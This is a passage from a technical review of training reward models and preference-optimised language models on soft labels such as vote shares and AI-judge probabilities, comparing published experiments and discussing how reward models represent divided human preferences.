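Their benchmark also tests underconfident labels, made by mixing each soft label from a reward model with its reverse. At a mixing rate of 20 percent, a label of 0.9 becomes 0.74. Rates below 50 percent never move a label across 0.5. AI judges mostly err in the opposite direction, with labels too close to 0 or 1, where the allowance is smallest.

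*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses another kind of grade, given to each response rather than to the pair. Its reward model assigns every response a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings, and the probability of preferring A is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. Annotators can also mark responses as good, normal or bad, and training then concentrates each distribution in the matching part of the scale. If both letters to the landlord are marked good, a hard label preferring one can separate them only within the good range, which limits the error it can cause.

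The label is still hard within those limits. The researchers show that their objective steadily moves the chosen response toward the top rating and the rejected one toward the bottom. They point out that a spread-out distribution can represent disagreement among annotators, but nothing in a hard-label loss makes its width match the actual split. Equal ratings also count as a failure to prefer A. If two responses have the same flat distribution over ten ratings, each has a 0.45 probability of beating the other, and the remaining 0.10 is the probability of a tie. A developer who wanted to train this model on vote shares would have to decide how to allocate that 0.10.

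## Do models trained on soft labels turn out better than models trained on hard ones?

Training on soft labels could help a model predict people's choices correctly more often, give more accurate probabilities for those choices, or write text that people prefer. The evidence is strongest for more accurate probabilities, while gains in correct predictions are small and uneven. Several experiments also found better text, but AI judges scored it, and part of the gain seems to come from keeping labels away from 0 and 1, regardless of what information they contain.

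### Text scored by the model that made the labels

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compares the widest range of losses. The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on judge probabilities from the larger PaLM 2-L, averaged over both orders of the responses. They rounded the same probabilities to get hard labels, so a pair's hard and soft labels always favoured the same response.

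One of their datasets, Plasma Plan, gives an everyday goal such as seeing a movie and asks for a list of steps. The other prompts came from Reddit TL;DR and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After training, PaLM 2-L compared each model's answers with answers from GPT-4 or from PaLM 2-L itself. An answer won if the judge gave it a probability of at least 0.5. These are the win rates in percent:

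| Prompts | Opponent | Before preference training | DPO, hard labels | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma Plan | GPT-4 | 24.5 | 66.2 | 35.7 | 72.4 |
| Plasma Plan | PaLM 2-L | 47.7 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | PaLM 2-L | 62.6 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Anthropic Harmless | PaLM 2-L | 62.8 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Reddit TL;DR | PaLM 2-L | 16.2 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |

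Conservative and geometric DPO used the same soft labels, but geometric DPO beat hard-label DPO in all five comparisons, while conservative DPO did worse than hard-label DPO in four. Soft IPO had mixed results. Against PaLM 2-L, it scored higher than hard-label IPO on the harmlessness prompts (81.9 percent versus 80.4) but lower on the helpfulness prompts (90.2 percent versus 91.1).

Win rates exaggerate some of these differences, because a win counts the same whether the judge's probability is 0.51 or 0.99. On Plasma Plan against GPT-4, the average probability was 55.9 percent for geometric DPO, 54.3 for hard-label DPO and 45.5 for conservative DPO. Geometric DPO's 6-point lead over hard-label DPO in wins corresponds to less than 2 points in average probability. The researchers report statistically significant improvements, but they trained each model only once, so the test doesn't cover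 variation between training runs.

The experiment also used PaLM 2-L at nearly every stage. It labelled the training pairs, wrote one response in each pair, helped select each model's final checkpoint, and judged the results. In a separate check on 861 pairs of plans, it agreed with human judgments 81.3 percent of the time. If its errors were random, the true differences between models would be larger than the measured ones. But a model trained on a judge's labels also learns the judge's preferences, and the same judge then favours the model that has learned them most thoroughly.

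A preference for longer plans could be one example. In the published samples, the two plans from conservative DPO have 3 and 6 steps, the two from hard-label DPO have 6 and 8, and the two from geometric DPO have 7 and 11. The win rates rise in the same order. Two plans per model are weak evidence, but the win rates aren't adjusted for length.

The researchers wrote new response pairs because the labels on the standard datasets were too extreme. Most fell between 0.95 and 1 or between 0.5 and 0.55, although the harmlessness data had more in between. On such data, geometric DPO mostly filters out near-ties. It still scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than hard-label DPO in comparisons with PaLM 2-L, versus 2.3 to 2.7 points higher on the new pairs.

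Soft labels didn't make training more resistant to label errors. When the researchers flipped 30 percent of the Plasma Plan labels, the win rate against PaLM 2-L fell by 4.4 points for geometric DPO and by 3.6 for hard-label DPO, although geometric DPO stayed ahead.

### Why better predictions can go with worse text

The researchers also tested how well the trained models predicted PaLM 2-L's choices between two plans. All of them did well on pairs like those in training. The hard-label DPO model's accuracy dropped from 94.0 percent on those pairs to 61.6 percent when GPT-4 had written one of the plans and 66.3 percent when GPT-3.5 had. The conservative DPO model had the best average accuracy, even though it wrote the worst plans.

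The simulated choice among 100 actions described earlier shows how this can happen, because an answer's final probability depends on both its reward and how likely it was before training. Suppose the starting model is 20 times as likely to write a dull answer as a good one, and 73 percent of people prefer the good one, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With β = 1, learning that gap exactly multiplies the odds of the good answer over the dull one by 2.7. The dull answer is still about seven times as likely, so greedy decoding will usually produce it.

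A model that has wrongly learned a gap of 5 multiplies the odds of writing the good answer by 148. It writes the good answer, but it also predicts that 99 percent of people prefer that answer. Lowering β to 0.2 would make the accurate model multiply the odds by 148 too, without making its predictions less accurate.

The language-model experiments also used greedy decoding, so the same explanation could apply to them. For Plasma Plan, the researchers report searching over β from 0.1 to 0.5 for hard-label and geometric DPO, but not for conservative DPO, which they ran at 0.1. With that β and a label of 0.8, conservative DPO stops once it has raised the preferred plan's probability relative to the other's by a factor of about a million. Over a plan of 100 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.15 per token, which may often be too small to change which token is most probable. Models trained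 with conservative DPO might therefore write better plans with a smaller β.

### Labels from human votes

*VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) made soft labels from Reddit users' votes on comments. With v₁ votes for one comment and v₂ for the other, the label is (v₁ + c)/(v₁ + v₂ + 2c), which for c = 1 is the smoothed share described earlier. A pair with 101 and 9 votes gets 0.91, while a pair with 15 and 14 gets 0.52. The paper used these labels as targets in the DPO loss and compared the results with those from hard labels and from uniform label smoothing.

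AlpacaEval, an automatic evaluation, compared each trained model with the model before preference training. The win rates are in percent, with standard deviations of about 1.5 to 2.2 points:

| Labels | Llama 7B, Reddit prompts | Llama 7B, AlpacaFarm prompts | Pythia 2.8B, Reddit prompts | Pythia 2.8B, AlpacaFarm prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 42.1 | 32.7 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| 0.9 for every pair | 42.3 | 35.0 | 49.5 | 51.6 |
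| 0.7 for every pair | 48.4 | 52.1 | 50.6 | 49.6 |
| From the votes | 51.8 | 55.4 | 53.4 | 57.1 |

Training on hard labels made Llama worse than it was before training. Labels based on annotators' votes reversed this decline, but using a constant label of 0.7 for every pair achieved 64 percent of the same improvement on Reddit prompts and 86 percent on AlpacaFarm prompts. Most of the benefit for Llama therefore came from limiting the reward gap rather than from knowing which pairs were close. For Pythia, constant labels did worse than hard ones, and vote-based labels beat hard ones only by an amount within the margin of error.

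The binomial formula treats every vote as a choice between the two comments, but a Reddit user can vote for both or may have seen only one. The counts therefore partly measure how many people saw each comment, so these labels are not strictly vote shares.

Kim and colleagues used Reddit votes as well, along with scores that GPT-4 gave to other responses. They turned the difference between two responses' scores into a soft label and tested the trained models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10:

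| Model | Source of the scores | Before preference training | DPO, hard labels | DPO, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | GPT-4 | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B | Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B | GPT-4 | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B | Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

Soft labels helped much more with Reddit votes than with GPT-4's scores, but this doesn't show that human votes are the better source. The two sets contain different pairs, and training on hard Reddit labels made the 7B model worse than it was before training, so part of the benefit of soft labels was avoiding that harm. Dropping the pairs with the closest scores and training on hard labels for the remaining 57 percent raised the 7B model's result from 6.49 to 7.08, about 80 percent of the way to the soft-label result. One advantage of the Reddit experiment is that GPT-4 judged the results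 but didn't make the labels.

With GPT-4's scores, the soft labels' lead of 0.13 for the 7B model is too small to trust without repeated runs. When Kim and colleagues removed only the tied pairs, 6 percent of the data, the hard-label result fell by 0.47. Unlike in Cho and colleagues' Llama results, uniform smoothing lowered this model's result, from 7.40 to 7.12. So making labels less extreme helps on its own only in some cases.

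### Labels from ten reward models

A developer with only one hard label per pair can still estimate how clear each preference is. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons in different random orders. They averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair, applied the logistic function, and trained a new reward model on the resulting probabilities. They call the average gap "preference strength", although it is estimated by models rather than reported by annotators.

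These soft labels can favor the response the annotator rejected. In one pair from Anthropic's data, a person asked how to study efficiently, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of study advice. The average gap was −5.86, so the annotator's choice got a label of 0.003. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average gap.

The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B with reinforcement learning, using the new reward model, and had GPT-4-turbo compare its answers with those of a model whose reward model had learned from the original hard labels. They also tested a simpler correction, which reversed the labels with the lowest average gaps and kept all labels hard. Each cell gives wins, ties and losses on 100 prompts:

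| Correction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries like those in training | Other summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed hard labels | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 53 / 5 / 42 | 53 / 12 / 35 |
| Soft labels | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 | 64 / 8 / 28 | 61 / 5 / 34 |

On harmlessness, where the improvement was greatest, reversing suspicious labels worked almost as well as grading every label. Soft labels did better on summaries, but the difference was 8 to 11 wins on 100 prompts, which could be chance. On Arena-Hard, the two corrected models scored 55.3 and 55.2 percent against the uncorrected one. Their gain therefore seems to come mainly from changing which response the label prefers. A comparison of soft and hard labels should separate that effect from the effect of grading.

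### Correct choices on new pairs

In the same experiments, the hard-label reward model's accuracy peaked at around 4,500 training steps and then fell, while the soft-label model's accuracy remained stable. The hard-label model still had the higher peak when tested on the original human choices, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers relabeled the test pairs with GPT-4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the hard-label model had fitted noise in the human labels. If some of that "noise" was a preference that annotators share but GPT-4 doesn't, the hard-label model had learned a real human preference.

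Kim and colleagues found that soft labels based on GPT-4's scores modestly improved average accuracy on RewardBench. It rose from 63.6 to 65.7 percent for a 2B reward model and from 73.3 to 74.6 percent for a 7B one, although the 7B model's accuracy on reasoning fell from 70.2 to 64.1 percent. Liu, Pan and colleagues, who used simulated graded labels, also found clearer gains on RewardBench than on held-out pairs from the training dataset.

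Training on soft labels can also make a reward model harder to exploit. Kim and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of several answers. When they raised the number of candidates from 64 to 256, MT-Bench scores improved with soft-label reward models but stayed level or fell slightly with hard-label ones.

### More accurate probabilities

Kim and colleagues also measured the calibration of their 7B DPO models on the part of RewardBench drawn mostly from existing preference datasets. Soft labels reduced the expected calibration error from 0.198 to 0.097. Accuracy also rose, from 58.3 to 67.7 percent, so the gain wasn't just from less confident predictions, which can lower the error on their own. Training on GPT-4's scores evidently helped the model predict the recorded choices, but each pair has only one label, so this test can't show whether the model's probabilities match the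 split among annotators.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to measure that match. They sampled ten verdicts per pair from Llama-3-70B and subtracted a margin from the reward gap in the loss, as in *Llama 2*. The margin was 1 when all ten agreed and 0 when they split evenly. For testing, three annotators guessed how many of ten people would prefer each response in 150 pairs. With the margin, the average difference between the reward model's probability and these guesses fell from 0.218 to 0.198 on familiar datasets and from 0.265 to 0.238 on new ones.

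The guesses are three people's forecasts rather than votes, so all three people could be wrong in the same way about what others like. The margin also doesn't depend on which response the ten verdicts favoured. If all ten of Llama's verdicts go against the human choice, the loss pushes the model hardest towards that choice, whereas a soft label built from the same verdicts would push it towards the other response.

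The clearest results come from ordinary classification with many human labels per item. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on vote shares and on majority labels, with ten runs of each. The KL divergence measures how much extra log loss comes from using the model's probabilities in place of the real split, so lower is better:

| Task | Labels per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, vote shares | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, vote shares |
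|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Ambiguous images | about 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Training on vote shares improved the models' probabilities on all three tasks, but their accuracy on only one. The KL divergence fell by 13, 16 and 32 percent. The 32 percent is the largest of the three reductions, though Singh and colleagues give it as the average.

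Majority labels also discard votes, so this comparison doesn't show whether the labels have to be soft. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) kept all the votes and changed only how the model received them. On images with human vote counts, one model trained on the vote shares, while another trained on a single hard label per image, redrawn from the votes before each pass through the data. Their log losses were nearly the same, 0.510 and 0.505, compared with 0.728 for majority labels and 0.626 for uniform smoothing. This agrees with the earlier algebra for separate votes and vote shares.

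Hard labels did much worse when the model trained on the same draw repeatedly. In a smaller set of runs, log loss was 0.503 with a new draw before every pass and 0.669 with each draw kept for 50 passes. Kim and colleagues observed similar overfitting in DPO. During the third pass, the hard-label model's reward gaps on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score dropped, while the soft-label model's score improved. A preference dataset with one vote per pair has no second vote to draw, so soft labels may help most when training makes several passes over such data.

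With only five votes per image, redrawn hard labels gave a slightly lower log loss than soft labels (0.560 against 0.586), but the difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. It is also unclear how far results on images apply to preferences, since Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on every annotator's label still scored pairs that annotators disagreed on about as decisively as pairs they agreed on.

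### Vote shares against judge probabilities

No study seems to have trained the same model on vote shares and on judge probabilities for the same pairs, but a brief search could have missed one. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* leaves human votes to future work because of their cost. *Constitutional AI* compared soft with hard labels, but both kinds came from an AI judge.

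A fair comparison would need pairs with perhaps ten votes each from people who match the intended users. The developer would also get a judge probability for every pair, in both orders. Training one model on each set of labels wouldn't be enough, because votes and judges sometimes favour different responses. A soft label contains a winner and a distance from 0.5, and the developer could combine these separately:

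| Winner from | Distance from 0.5 from | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Votes | The effect of vote shares |
| Votes | Judge | Whether the judge knows which pairs are close |
| Judge | Votes | The cost of the judge's choice of winner |
| Judge | Judge | The effect of judge probabilities |
| Votes | Another pair, chosen at random | The effect of softness alone |

The last row keeps the overall distribution of labels but removes the information about which pairs are close. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran a related control by shuffling whole vote distributions among images. Their model's accuracy fell to 12 percent, close to chance, because shuffling also changed the most popular answer. Shuffling only the distances would keep the winners the same. Adding two models, one trained on hard labels and one on judge probabilities calibrated to a separate set of votes, would show whether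 a few hundred human votes can make up for the difference between the sources.

Each model would need its own search over β and several training runs. New annotators would then vote on held-out pairs to measure each model's accuracy and Brier score. Other people would compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. If they preferred one model's answers 53 percent of the time, about 1,100 independent comparisons would put that result two standard errors from an even split. Collecting ten votes on each of 10,000 training pairs would take 100,000 votes, so most of the cost would come from collecting labels.

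## Can a single reward score represent divided preferences?

Accurate labels are of limited use if a reward model can't represent them. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response one score, so its predictions for A against B and B against C determine its prediction for A against C. People's votes don't have to follow that rule, even when many people vote carefully.

### Vote shares that no scores can match

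Suppose 70 percent of people prefer response A to B, and 70 percent prefer B to C. Each share requires a reward gap of 0.85. The gap between A and C must then be 1.69, so the model has to predict that 84 percent of people prefer A to C. But if each person simply has a consistent ranking of the three, the true share could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. In this population it is 40 percent:

| Ranking, best first | Share of people |
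|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| C, A, B | 30% |
| B, C, A | 30% |

A reward model trained on the exact vote shares gives A the highest reward, then B, then C, with a gap of 0.13 between each response and the next. It predicts that 57 percent of people prefer A to C, but 60 percent actually prefer C to A. This happens because minimising the cross-entropy makes each response's predicted shares against all the others add up to the same total as its actual shares. Those totals are 1.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C. Ranking options by these totals is a voting rule called the Borda count, and Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that Bradley-Terry training follows it. The Borda count depends on which responses are compared, so adding a fourth response can change the order of the first three even if nobody's preferences change.

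If the three groups are equal in size, the shares for A over B, B over C and C over A are all 2/3. The log-odds around this cycle add up to 3 ln 2, or 2.08, but reward gaps around any cycle must add up to zero. The best scalar fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 0.5 for every pair. A population that found the three responses equally good would produce the same rewards.

Dong and colleagues examine how such cycles interact with a reward model's representation, the set of features it computes from a response before turning them into a score. They split the excess cross-entropy, the loss beyond that of a model that predicts every share exactly, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating responses as identical when people distinguish between them. The agreement cost comes from shares that no single score can fit, even after the model has merged the responses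 it treats as identical. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can expose more cycles, which raises the agreement cost.

In the cycle above, a model whose features can't distinguish A from C has an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. A model that can distinguish all three has the same excess loss, but all of it is agreement cost. A model can ignore extra features, so adding them can't raise the lowest loss it could reach. In tests on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features. Cycles alone can't explain that result, which probably also reflects imperfect fitting.

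It is hard to say how often cycles occur in preference data for chat models, because finding one takes at least three responses to the same prompt and many votes on each pair. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, so any vote share strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some reward gap, and a single score could in principle represent every split in the dataset.

### Reward models that don't recognize a split

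Even without cycles, reward models may fail to learn which pairs divide people. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, using either majority labels or all individual votes, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher:

| Held-out pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all votes |
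|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on the better response | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Each response had someone who significantly preferred it | 0.820 | 0.690 |

Training on all votes made the model less confident everywhere, but it still gave nearly the same probability on agreed pairs (0.669) as on diverging ones (0.663). On HelpSteer2, the two probabilities differed only slightly (0.718 on agreed pairs and 0.678 on diverging ones).

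A Bradley-Terry model could assign a large reward gap to agreed pairs and a small one to diverging pairs, but this one hadn't learned to distinguish them from the text. It also correctly predicted only 64.8 percent of individual annotators' choices. A larger model or more training pairs might do better. But however good the training, a single score can't distinguish an even split between two groups with strong preferences from general indifference, because the right reward gap is zero in both cases.

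### Rewards with a mean and a variance

Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives each response a normal distribution of rewards, with a mean and a variance that the model predicts from the text. The difference between two responses' rewards is then also normally distributed. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The probability that the difference falls in each range is the predicted share of annotators who give that label, and training brings these predictions closer to the actual labels. During training, the method also treats the two rewards as correlated, more strongly when more annotators called a tie.

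Suppose two responses have the same mean reward. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90 percent of annotators will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20 percent will call a tie and 23 percent will significantly prefer each response. A Bradley-Terry model would give a reward gap of zero in both cases.

To find divisive pairs, the researchers took the distance between the two means and subtracted a multiple of the two standard deviations. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Chance is 0.5. On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.458 for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels to 0.615 with this method, while accuracy in predicting choices stayed almost the same. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the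 distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings for each response reached 0.648, compared with 0.482 for Bradley-Terry. Both alternatives to Bradley-Terry detect disagreement, but they would still rank more than a third of such comparisons the wrong way round.

The graded labels seem to matter as much as the variance. When the researchers trained a mean-variance model only on which response won, its AUROC on MultiPref was 0.549 and its accuracy fell to 53 percent. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify a weakness of such training. If each response's reward is normal with mean r and standard deviation s, the probability of preferring A is

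P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As with the prompt-dependent noise scale described earlier, only a ratio matters, so choices between pairs can't determine the scale of the means or the standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues' fixed cut-offs for ties and slight preferences avoid this problem, because doubling every mean and standard deviation would change the predicted number of ties.

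Fang and colleagues instead fix the scale with two quality thresholds, which they call anchors. The model also learns the probability that each response's reward exceeds each threshold. These two probabilities determine the reward's mean and standard deviation. With thresholds at −1 and 1, a reward that exceeds the lower threshold 98 percent of the time and the upper one 50 percent of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it exceeds the lower threshold only 84 percent of the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

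A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref vote shares and anchor labels from the AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 80.4 percent accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7 percent for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same shares. It was slightly less accurate on another benchmark, PPE-P (58.2 against 59.3 percent). The Bradley-Terry model did not receive the anchor labels, so the gain on RewardBench may come from the judge's extra information about quality rather than from modelling variance. The anchors came from a single judge's scores or an existing reward model, not from several people, so the learned variance may partly measure how hard those scores are to predict from the text rather than how much people disagree.

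### Several reward functions instead of one

Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement with an ensemble of reward functions, each of which ranks responses in its own way. Function j has a weight αⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble's predicted share for A over B is the total weight of the functions that score A higher:

p̂(A, B) = Σ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(A) > rⱼ(B)].

The researchers call an ensemble ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between p̂ and the population preference probability is at most ε. Only the order in which each function ranks the responses matters, not the size of the gaps between its scores. Three functions with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, one for each ranking in the first table, therefore reproduce every vote share exactly. Three equally weighted functions do the same for the cycle.

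Finding such an ensemble is much harder than checking one. For a single prompt with m responses and exactly known shares, a perfect ensemble of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions exists, but Halpern and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this in every case in time that grows only polynomially with m. They prove this by showing that an efficient method would also solve the known hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible run backwards.

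An approximate ensemble can be small. If we draw k annotators at random and give each one's preferences a weight of 1/k, the resulting share is a vote share from k people. Its expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one choice of k annotators must do as well as the average, so 1/(4ε) annotators, rounded up, are enough to keep the average squared error to ε. Twenty-five functions are enough for an average squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1. Eight are enough for 0.031, or a typical error of 0.18. But the argument assumes that each function reproduces one person's preferences perfectly, and nobody knows how to train such functions from anonymous votes.

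The researchers train the functions one at a time. They fit the first to the vote shares with a squared-error loss. They fit each later function to the remaining error, which is the vote share minus the current ensemble's prediction, and then adjust all the weights to reduce the training error. This procedure doesn't ensure that any actual person holds the preferences that the second or third function represents.

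They trained ensembles of eight reward functions from Llama-3-8B on four datasets and plotted the squared error on held-out prompts, but did not state the values. Two to four functions were enough to beat the lowest possible error of a single function, and the gains tapered off at around six. However, the comparison is too easy because it treats a single reward as a firm vote for one response, a prediction of 0 or 1, although a Bradley-Terry model can predict 0.7. If a fraction p of people chose the more popular response, the best firm vote has a squared error of (1 − p)², and a prediction of 0.5 has an error of (p − ½)². The first error exceeds the second by ¾ − p, so predicting 0.5 for every pair also beats the best single function whenever the average majority share is below 75 percent. The reported average is 74 percent for HelpSteer2 and 63 percent for MultiPref, though ties distort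 the second figure. An ensemble would have to beat a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares to show that one score is not enough.

Even perfect pairwise calibration leaves some facts about the population undetermined, such as how many people like each response best. If half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and B is nobody's favourite. If people are spread equally over all six possible rankings, every pair still splits evenly, but B is the favourite of a third. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking annotators to rank larger sets of responses.

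### What to do with a 60/40 split

An accurate prediction that 60 percent of users prefer A and 40 percent prefer B doesn't settle what a chat model should write. Suppose these are the only two responses, the model initially writes them equally often, and each user has a definite preference. The table shows how often users would get the response they prefer:

| Policy | Users who prefer A | Users who prefer B | All users |
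|---|---|---|---|
| Always write A | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Write A 60 percent of the time | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Guess the user's preference, correctly 80 percent of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ask, and get a clear answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Maximizing the average reward means always writing A. How close standard training comes to this depends on β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If 60 percent of people prefer A, the calibrated reward gap is 0.41, which makes the model write A 98 percent of the time with β = 0.1 but only 60 percent of the time with β = 1. When the model knows nothing about the user, no other policy satisfies more people than always writing A. But the same people, such as those who like short answers, may be in the minority on many prompts, and would then nearly always get the answer they like less. Votes also don't record how much people care. If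 the 60 percent would gain a little from A and the 40 percent would lose a lot, writing B could give the higher average benefit.

Sampling in proportion gives the minority its preferred response some of the time and keeps the model's output varied. Halpern and colleagues recommend it especially for creative work, where someone who asks for several story ideas benefits from seeing different ones. For a single request, it does worse than always writing A because it gives many people in the majority a response they like less and satisfies only some of the minority. It also works badly when the split comes from mistakes. If 40 percent of annotators voted for a letter that cites a nonexistent tenancy rule, a model that samples in proportion will cite that rule in 40 percent of its letters.

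A calibrated ensemble doesn't guarantee proportional output either. A model may keep writing a response that its reward function ranks lower if the starting model strongly favours that response, as in the earlier example of the good and dull answers. Halpern and colleagues' definition assumes a β small enough that each model nearly always writes the response its reward function ranks higher.

Adapting to the user can satisfy both groups. In this example, it does better than always writing A if the model guesses the user's preference correctly more than 60 percent of the time. One way to adapt is to choose the function in an ensemble that best matches a preference the user has stated. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, use a language model, guided by a few examples, to compare possible responses on specific attributes. They report better results than several earlier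 methods on two benchmarks, one of them adapted from HelpSteer2. But Halpern and colleagues warn that close personalization can reinforce users' biases and create echo chambers, which is one reason they prefer a small ensemble to a separate model for each person.

Asking users which response they want is most useful when they are evenly divided. Compared with always writing the more popular response, asking helps the minority, here 40 percent of users, if they answer clearly, but it adds a turn for everyone. With a 95/5 split, it would help only one user in twenty. Some users may also have no clear answer. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) question the assumption that people can always choose decisively between two options, since one person may have conflicting priorities. A tenant who wants both to sound firm and to stay on good terms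 with the landlord might reasonably ask to see both letters.

AI judges may discourage models from asking clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues had a judge score responses to ambiguous prompts from 1 to 10. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Each score covered only that one response, not the better answer that a clarifying question might have led to. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize clarifying questions, even where most users would be glad to answer them.
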